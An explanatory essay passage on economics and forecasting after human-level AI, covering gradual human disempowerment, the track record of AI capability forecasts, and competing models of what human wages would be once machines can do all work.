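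People may welcome much of this change, since AI can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another. Human art need not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future with the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence on the countries around them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that any of these institutions would protect people from the others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying. If a government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the government at a time when it no longer needs them. Universal basic capital would reduce that dependence, but the state would still have to enforce people's claim to their shares.

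### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of them as forecasts, but it is less useful for deciding what people would keep after HLMI, when most of that progress would already have happened.

A better reply is that societies often look after people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work and few could fight, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, because retired people vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, probably in part because it was a democracy long before it found any. Countries that have strong institutions when advanced AI arrives may likewise keep them. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners have working children, so neither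 case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

Voters could also act while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own and taxing the revenue it generates. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each means giving up some of the benefits of AI. Companies would look for ways around them, and countries without them would pull ahead. Only broad international agreement would remove that pressure, and such agreement is hard to reach when powerful countries expect to gain from the technology, as the weapons talks show.

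It is unclear how fast this would happen. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure human influence. They propose tracking signs such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how complicated new laws become. If those figures barely moved as AI took over more work, that would count against their theory.

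Obedient AI could also work for ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with institutions too fast and complicated for people to follow. A tenant's delegate could read every new housing law overnight and object to any clause that would hurt her. This may be their most promising remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. But a landlord could afford far more compute for his own delegate, so tenants might need the state to pay for theirs.

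## How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at everything range from years to many decades away, and one way to choose between them is to check which forecasters have been right so far. In the past ten years, AI improved at mathematics and programming faster than most forecasters expected. Some expected robots to progress faster than they have, and the founders of AI research expected human-level machines far too soon.

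### Milestones from 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones and master several jobs. Each forecast date is the year by which respondents, on average, gave AI even odds of succeeding. They noted that the nearer dates would later show how reliable the experts were, and ten years on, many of those dates have arrived.

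| Milestone | Even odds by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | missed its date |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | reached |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | reached early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | started on a few routes |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | only parts of the job |
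| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | reached early |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | not reached |
| Do publishable mathematics research, including choosing the theorems | 2059 | partly reached |

Grace and colleagues set no tests to settle these questions, so some verdicts are matters of judgment. The verdict on translation is fairly clear, because the standard was low and chatbots had met it for widely spoken languages by 2024. For essays, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top mark in the American Advanced Placement history exam, which includes essay questions.

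The jobs are harder to judge, since a machine has to do them better and more cheaply than a person. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but driving a few motorway routes is a small part of what truck drivers do. Self-service checkouts take payment but don't help customers find a coat that fits. Surgeons steer most surgical robots themselves. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers would pay as much to finish a story they believed AI had written as one they believed a person had written, but the experiment tested a short story, not a bestselling novel.

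The forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026 it scored 94 per cent on FrontierMath, where only about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, the level of the Putnam contest. The 2016 researchers' forecast for the Putnam milestone was therefore more than twenty years too late. AI has also come much closer to doing mathematics research than they expected, though people still choose many of the questions.

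The experts also got the order wrong, expecting machines to fold laundry and drive trucks decades before matching the best mathematics students. Moravec's paradox was already well known, yet the experts mostly ranked the tasks by how hard people find them.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

The writer Benjamin Todd checked his own predictions and other people's against what happened between early 2025 and October 2026, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever a company leader promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

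Todd mostly compares predicted figures with actual ones, on fairly few questions. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. AI had scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent nine months later.

Revenue is a useful second check because it shows how much customers will pay for AI, which test scores don't measure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too low. Its largest company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. However, $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, so forecasters could be badly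 wrong about AI revenue and still be right about how much of all human work AI does.

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that its future pace would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that, when a test is new, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20. However, he and most others were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

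Hardly anyone expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems as early as it apparently did. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The October 2023 survey had given a date of around 2050, so the forecast had moved later. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and an AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. He himself had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

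### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

A group with much shorter timelines was better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They found the survey mostly through the site's newsletter and social media, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

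| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Research-style mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
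| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a year before the date for which Todd gave his lower figure. They were much less accurate about the world outside the tests, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern threefold. They were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Of the revenue ranges they gave with 80 per cent confidence, only 58 per cent contained the answer.

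Confusion about the question probably explains little of how far the revenue forecasts fell short. Many respondents multiplied the latest figure by two or three, in line with past growth, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI quotes Patel's view that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are some evidence against his claim about usefulness.

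The review's most important result for the wider dispute is that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about the AI research tests than those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about how much the tests have to do with it, and scoring their short-range forecasts won't settle that disagreement.

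### Longer software tasks

Forecasters often bet on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times people with relevant skills on software tasks, then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

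In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which roughly matched the forecasts more than seven months before the end of the year.

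The median expert also expected the horizon at 80 per cent success to reach eight hours by 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that task lengths have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would have passed eight hours in early October 2026.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Extending the trend is also a problem because a tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26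 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The next month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In March Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Faisal reports that by November models could complete tasks about a working week long. If that is a 50 per cent horizon, it is at the top of her January range and well below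 her revised guess.

Some people had expected even faster progress in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes arguments he had found fairly compelling for a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later.

None of these forecasts concerned ordinary work. METR's testers, like new employees, start with no knowledge of the project, and its tasks mostly come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending the trend gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and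 177 times the horizon at Google, which are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.

Redwood Research had estimated a much smaller gap, of two or three times, at a 50 per cent success rate. The choice of success rate may explain some of the difference. If one request in four is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, no AI could succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam has replied to this objection and to another, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even if he overstates the gap several times over, forecasters who were right about METR's tasks could still be very wrong about office work.

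METR has begun to test less tidy tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newer results. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Almost nobody has a record of forecasting how models will score on tasks like these.

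### Predictions that came too early

The pioneers of AI expected progress to come sooner than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

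The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985, but that year computers still couldn't reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. These early forecasters had seen machines succeed at logic and games, which people find difficult, and assumed that easier tasks would soon follow. Inferring from AI's mathematical results in 2026 that robot plumbers must be close is a similar leap. Today's forecasters have better evidence, including years of measured trends and systems that can at least attempt most tasks on a computer, but the trends they have measured most carefully don't cover work on building sites or in nursing homes.

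Recent predictions have failed too. By August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five of the twelve it tracks and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as correct. The other four came too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
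- a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

One out of five sounds much worse than Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the two use different scoring. A prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss on the website but as nearly right for Todd. The website also lists the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to have early dates. Under Todd's rule that things take one to three times as long as promised, something promised in two years would take two to six, but nobody knows whether the rule holds over periods that long.

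### From past errors to a date for everything

If AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were decades too late, their date for HLMI may be decades too late as well. How far to move that date depends on which parts of the forecast were wrong.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects HLMI in 2060 because she thinks AI will need ten years to master work on computers and then another 24 to master physical work. She learns that progress on computer work is twice as fast as she believed, so the first stage will take five years. If physical work still needs 24 years, her new date is 2055. If it speeds up just as much, the date is 2043. The record of the past two years gives her good reason to shorten the first stage but very little evidence about the second, which accounts for most of the wait. She might shorten the second stage too if she expects AI to design the robots, but then she is relying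 on an argument about the feedback loop rather than on anyone's past accuracy.

Large numbers of forecasters don't solve this problem either. Averaging helps a lot when people make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out, and much less when they all make the same one. For a group whose members are equally accurate:

typical error of the average = typical error of one person × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

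n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose 1,000 people each make a forecast that is typically off by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, the average forecast will typically be off by about four months. If the correlation is 0.5, it will typically be off by about seven years, and adding another thousand people would hardly improve it.

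Forecasters' errors seem to be strongly correlated. The LEAP panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave nearly the same forecast for software tasks, and AI reached that level months earlier than all three groups expected. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 share many of the same figures, so they could all be too early. Forecasts also differ by background. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave even odds of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and citations made no clear difference.

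The record gives good reason to distrust anyone who said in 2025 that AI was about to stall, and fairly good reason to take short-term forecasts about programming and mathematics seriously. Evidence on the forecasts for physical and social jobs is still missing, but it will start to arrive in 2027. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that by that year a machine could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person, and they gave the same odds for shop work by 2031.

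## What human work would earn if machines could do all of it

People may still find work after machines can do every job, but that advantage is weak if the work pays almost nothing. Two analyses of what people would earn start from nearly the same premise and reach very different answers. In the first, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, although they shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy. In the second, wages will probably fall below what a person needs to stay alive. The results differ mostly because the first analysis leaves out land and energy.

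### Why machines would do some of all the essential work

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, treats the economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) as a list of tasks, each of which can be done by a person or by a certain amount of compute. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every task with a finite amount of compute, even if that amount is so large that nobody would choose to use it. For physical tasks, he counts the energy that machines need as part of the compute. In his model, the amount of compute needed for each task eventually stops changing, while the world's supply grows without limit.

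Whether machines take over a task depends on whether the economy can keep growing without more of it. Output can't grow forever unless the amount of each kind of bottleneck work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work includes energy production, food, infrastructure and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while the economy grows, without that work becoming extremely valuable. It might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and even academic economics.

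Suppose an economy produces only houses, and each house needs a set of plans and a wiring job. An AI uses 1 unit of compute to draw the plans and 10 units to do the wiring. There are 100 people, and each can either draw one set of plans or wire one house in a day. With 100 units of compute a day, the AI draws 100 sets of plans and the people wire 100 houses. Each side specialises completely, as in the simplest examples of comparative advantage.

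Now suppose compute grows to 1,200 units a day. If the AI still drew only plans, it could produce 1,200 sets, but people could wire only 100 houses. Builders do better by using 200 units for plans and 1,000 for wiring. The AI then wires 100 houses, people wire another 100, and output doubles. Any bottleneck task that only people do would limit output in the same way, so machines eventually do at least some of every such task.

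This is consistent with Ricardo. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example implies only that at least one of the two countries will specialise. If one country is big enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. AI is the big country, so people can keep wiring houses alongside the machines, but the cost of compute determines what their work is worth.

### The ceiling on wages

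Like the cook competing with an AI, a person who wires a house can earn no more than it would cost to replace her, which here is the price of 10 units of compute. Her pay also wouldn't fall much below that, because builders would compete to hire anyone who cost less than the compute she replaced.

Supplementary work can pay less. Suppose one more evening of live music is worth $60 to the audience, and the compute needed to replace the musician costs $100. Nobody will use a machine, and the musician earns $60. If audiences came to value the evening at $150, a machine would be worth using, so her pay couldn't rise above $100. According to Restrepo, some supplementary work stays human because there are already so many people to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

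If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's equation for total output is

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

- Y is the economy's total output.
- Q is the total amount of compute.
- s is a particular skill, and H(s) is the amount of labour available from people who have it.
- CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one unit of that labour in whichever of its tasks takes the most compute.
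- Σ means that the products of CEU(s) and H(s) are added up for all skills.
- A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.

In the housing example, a house takes 1 + 10 = 11 units of compute, so A is 1/11. The people can do either job, but they save the most compute by wiring, so their CEU is 10. Output is (1,200 + 10 × 100) ÷ 11 = 200 houses a day, as before.

In most economies so far, more machinery has made workers more productive, because a machine needed someone to run it. The plus sign in the equation means that after AGI, compute adds to output by itself and no longer makes a worker's contribution more valuable. Each person therefore earns A × CEU(s), or 10/11 of a house a day, however much compute there is.

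| Compute per day | Houses per day | Total wages, in houses | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before AI) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1,200 units | 200 | 91 | 45% |
| 10,000 units | 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 units | 91,000 | 91 | 0.1% |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero while wages stay the same. The rest of the income goes to the owners of compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

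### All human brains and all AI chips

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing capacity to suggest how small the labour share could become. In his model it can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + all other compute)

If each of 8 billion human brains does between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, together they do between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo estimates that all the computers in the economy can do about 10²¹.

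That figure is now out of date. At the end of March 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the speed of one H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations a second, forty times Restrepo's figure. This estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that such counts cover only the largest chip designers and rely on specified speeds, which the chips may not reach in practice. The operations also use less precise arithmetic than estimates of the brain's computing power usually assume.

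Even so, human brains are still ahead by a factor of between 200 and 200,000. The ceiling on the labour share is therefore over 99 per cent, which is effectively no limit. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) could easily give the opposite impression, because it puts the capacity of all human brains combined at 10¹⁸, which is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain.

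Computers could match the combined capacity of all human brains within decades. The amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*). If total compute grew that fast, it would match all human brains in about six years on the low estimate of the brain's capacity and about thirteen on the high one. The world's compute grew much more slowly between 1980 and 2007, about a thousandfold. At that pace, matching all human brains would take about 21 years on the low estimate or 48 on the high one, and after a hundred years the labour share could be at most about two parts in a million. If compute ever reached 10⁵⁴ operations a second, a long-run possibility that Restrepo cites, the share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

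But growth may not continue even at the slower pace. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo's paper, points out that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If neither chips nor algorithms improved, costs would rise in proportion to computing power. Companies might then stop adding compute while people were still cheaper for many tasks, and the labour share would settle above zero.

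Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute it takes to replace a worker, since an AI might need far more than a brain does for one task and far less for another. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) instead estimate how many AI agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. The agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees using the most capable models, or as many hours as 8 billion using cheaper ones. But an hour of an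 agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### Work that no amount of compute can replace

Restrepo assumes that a finite, though perhaps enormous, amount of compute can make up for anything a machine lacks, including the human touch. He asks whether a patient would really insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was always available.

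Thompson and colleagues reply that this is hard to imagine for athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They don't think this exception undermines Restrepo's conclusions about growth, since machines could keep the economy growing without replacing athletes. It could matter more for the labour share. If people kept spending a fixed proportion of their growing incomes on services that only humans could provide, wages in those services would rise with the economy and the labour share would not fall to zero. Imas and Trammell disagree about whether people would spend that way.

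The mathematics also assumes that doubling the amount of every kind of work would double the value people get from it. Thompson and colleagues doubt this, because people want a different mix of things as they get richer, a change that could help or hurt human workers.

### Why total wages would end higher

In Restrepo's model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy without AI. To prove this, he imagines that a small group of workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce moves to a zone without AI. They work the old way, so they make as much as they did before AGI. If workers outside the zone earned less than that, employers could profit by hiring them to work the old way too, and competition for workers would push wages back up.

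In the housing example, 100 people without AI can plan and wire 50 houses a day. Once AI can do both jobs and has plenty of compute, their combined wages are worth 91 houses a day. If engineers then cut the compute needed for wiring from 10 units to 1, those wages fall to 50 houses. If engineers cut it further, the workers switch to drawing plans, and their wages rise again. As a group, the workers never earn less than they could without AI.

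But some workers can lose a great deal. Suppose half the people can only draw plans and the other half can only wire houses, and that before AI they shared the proceeds equally, at half a house each a day. After AGI, with wiring at 10 units, an electrician earns 10/11 of a house a day and a planner earns 1/11. Total wages are still 50 houses a day, but the planners' pay has fallen by more than 80 per cent.

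Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no AI or compute, whereas people today already work alongside machines. Suppose AI can draw plans but can't yet do wiring. All 100 people wire houses, and because their labour is scarce and compute is plentiful, together they earn nearly the full value of 100 houses. When AI learns to do wiring, their combined wages fall to the value of 91 houses, or 50 if wiring takes only 1 unit of compute. They still earn at least as much as people did before AI, but less than they did just before it learned wiring.

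Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If compute is scarce, automation is gradual and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Workers whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn a large premium in the meantime. Lichtenberg gives a possible current example: construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than those on other sites. They would lose that premium once machines could do all their tasks.

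Compute seems to be scarce now. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Thompson and colleagues expect a shortage of compute to hold back automation in some tasks and AI's lack of ability to hold it back in others.

Wages could even keep rising after AGI. In another version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology multiplies the output of people and machines alike. Suppose compute grows by 10 per cent a year and technology, slowed by discoveries becoming harder, improves by 5 per cent. Output then grows by about 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because income from compute grows faster than wages.

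### When land runs short

The argument about a zone without AI works only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. Suppose each house also needs a plot of land, and only 1,000 plots become available each day. Once there is enough compute to build 1,000 houses a day, extra compute is useless, so the price of compute falls to zero. Wages also fall to zero, because all a worker does is save compute, which is now worthless. The landowners then receive all the income. Moving to a zone without AI wouldn't help the workers, since they would need plots there too and would have to outbid the companies using AI.

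Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down in this case, but replies that AGI could also help increase the supply of resources such as land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. People do own them as a group, but that doesn't help a worker who rents her home and owns no land.

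This kind of scarcity is central to the essay on wages that Matthew Barnett wrote for Epoch AI in 2025. By AGI he means technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is again total output, but A is now the level of technology. L is labour, including the work that AI does; K is capital, such as factories and roads; and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. They determine how much output rises when each input increases.

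If labour, capital and land all double, output doubles and wages stay the same. But investment can't create more land. If only labour and capital double, output less than doubles, and each worker adds less than before. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay fixed, wages are divided by nᶜ.

| Value of c | Wages after labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | After they grow a million-fold |
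|---|---|---|
| 0 (land doesn't matter) | 100% of the old level | 100% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 1.6% |

If c is small, wages fall slowly. At 0.1, technology would only need to double to offset a thousandfold increase in labour and capital. But the table measures wages against everything the economy produces, and a poor worker spends much of her money on food and housing, which need land. In Barnett's formula, wages fall a thousandfold relative to rents, whatever the value of c. If a month's pay once rented 1,000 square metres of farmland, it would then rent only one. Whether she could still eat would depend on how much food technology made it possible to produce on that square metre.

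Before the Industrial Revolution, if wages fell below subsistence, the minimum needed to keep a person alive, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett argues that wages would not recover if AI could do the same work, because companies could replace the missing workers with machines. Wages could then stay as low as the cost of running the machines. He expects that cost eventually to fall below the cost of feeding a person, because an AI doesn't get tired and could do more work with the same energy.

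In the short run, Barnett is more concerned about capital. The world's compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. If the number of AI workers grew much faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they needed, each additional worker would produce less and wages could fall sharply. But AI could speed up construction and invention, which he thinks might keep wages up for many years.

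He doesn't think technology can keep improving forever. If productivity rose by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would grow about 10¹²⁹-fold, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows enough, the shortage of land and energy will outweigh its benefits, and further growth in AI will push wages down.

Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these figures from the formula, and he also allowed for other things that could keep wages up, such as customers who prefer humans and laws that protect workers. He is more optimistic about living standards, since people could also have income from investments, government or charity.

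The argument about the limits of technology is convincing over 30,000 years, but it doesn't show that progress will run out within the next hundred. Barnett thinks those limits are far away. For wages to fall below subsistence this century, AI would have to exhaust most useful inventions very quickly, or the supply of AI workers would have to grow too fast for technology to keep up. Either is possible, but his 2 in 3 estimate depends on judgments about speed that don't come from the formula.

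### What divides the two results

Restrepo and Barnett both assume that machines can do every job and that competing employers pay workers what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might become politically powerful enough to make the second assumption false. In both Restrepo's and Barnett's models, human workers' share of income approaches zero as the number of machines grows, but the models differ on what happens to wages.

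| | Restrepo | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources besides labour | compute, which keeps growing | land and energy, which investment can't increase |
| Value of adding more AI | settles at a fixed level above zero | keeps falling unless technology improves |
| If technology stops improving | wages hold steady | wages fall as AI and capital grow |
| What wages are compared with | total wages in an economy without AI | what one person needs to survive |

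The most important difference is whether c is zero. If land were added to Restrepo's equation as Barnett includes it, wages would fall towards zero as compute grew, however small c was, unless technology kept improving. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about rare earth minerals. They write that Restrepo's results require AI to be able to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

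If AI is making land, energy and minerals the main limit on growth, the share of income that goes to their owners should rise, and economists can measure that share. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A hundred times as much compute at the same efficiency would need thousands of gigawatts, roughly all the electricity the world now generates. Energy could therefore become scarce long before land does, although chips are becoming more efficient and companies can build more power stations.

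Researchers could also track how much compute it takes to replace an hour of human work in different jobs. Counting operations per second isn't enough. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Real wages wouldn't necessarily fall if AI needed less compute to do the same work. If wiring and planning both took half as much compute, an electrician would save half as much compute per job, but each unit of compute would build twice as many houses, so her pay would still buy as much. She would be worse off if wiring took less compute but the things she buys did not.

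The most direct test is how many hours an ordinary worker has to work to pay for food, rent and electricity. If those hours kept falling as AI took over more jobs, land and energy would not yet be the problem Barnett fears. If they rose while the economy grew quickly, that would suggest machines were outbidding people for basic necessities.
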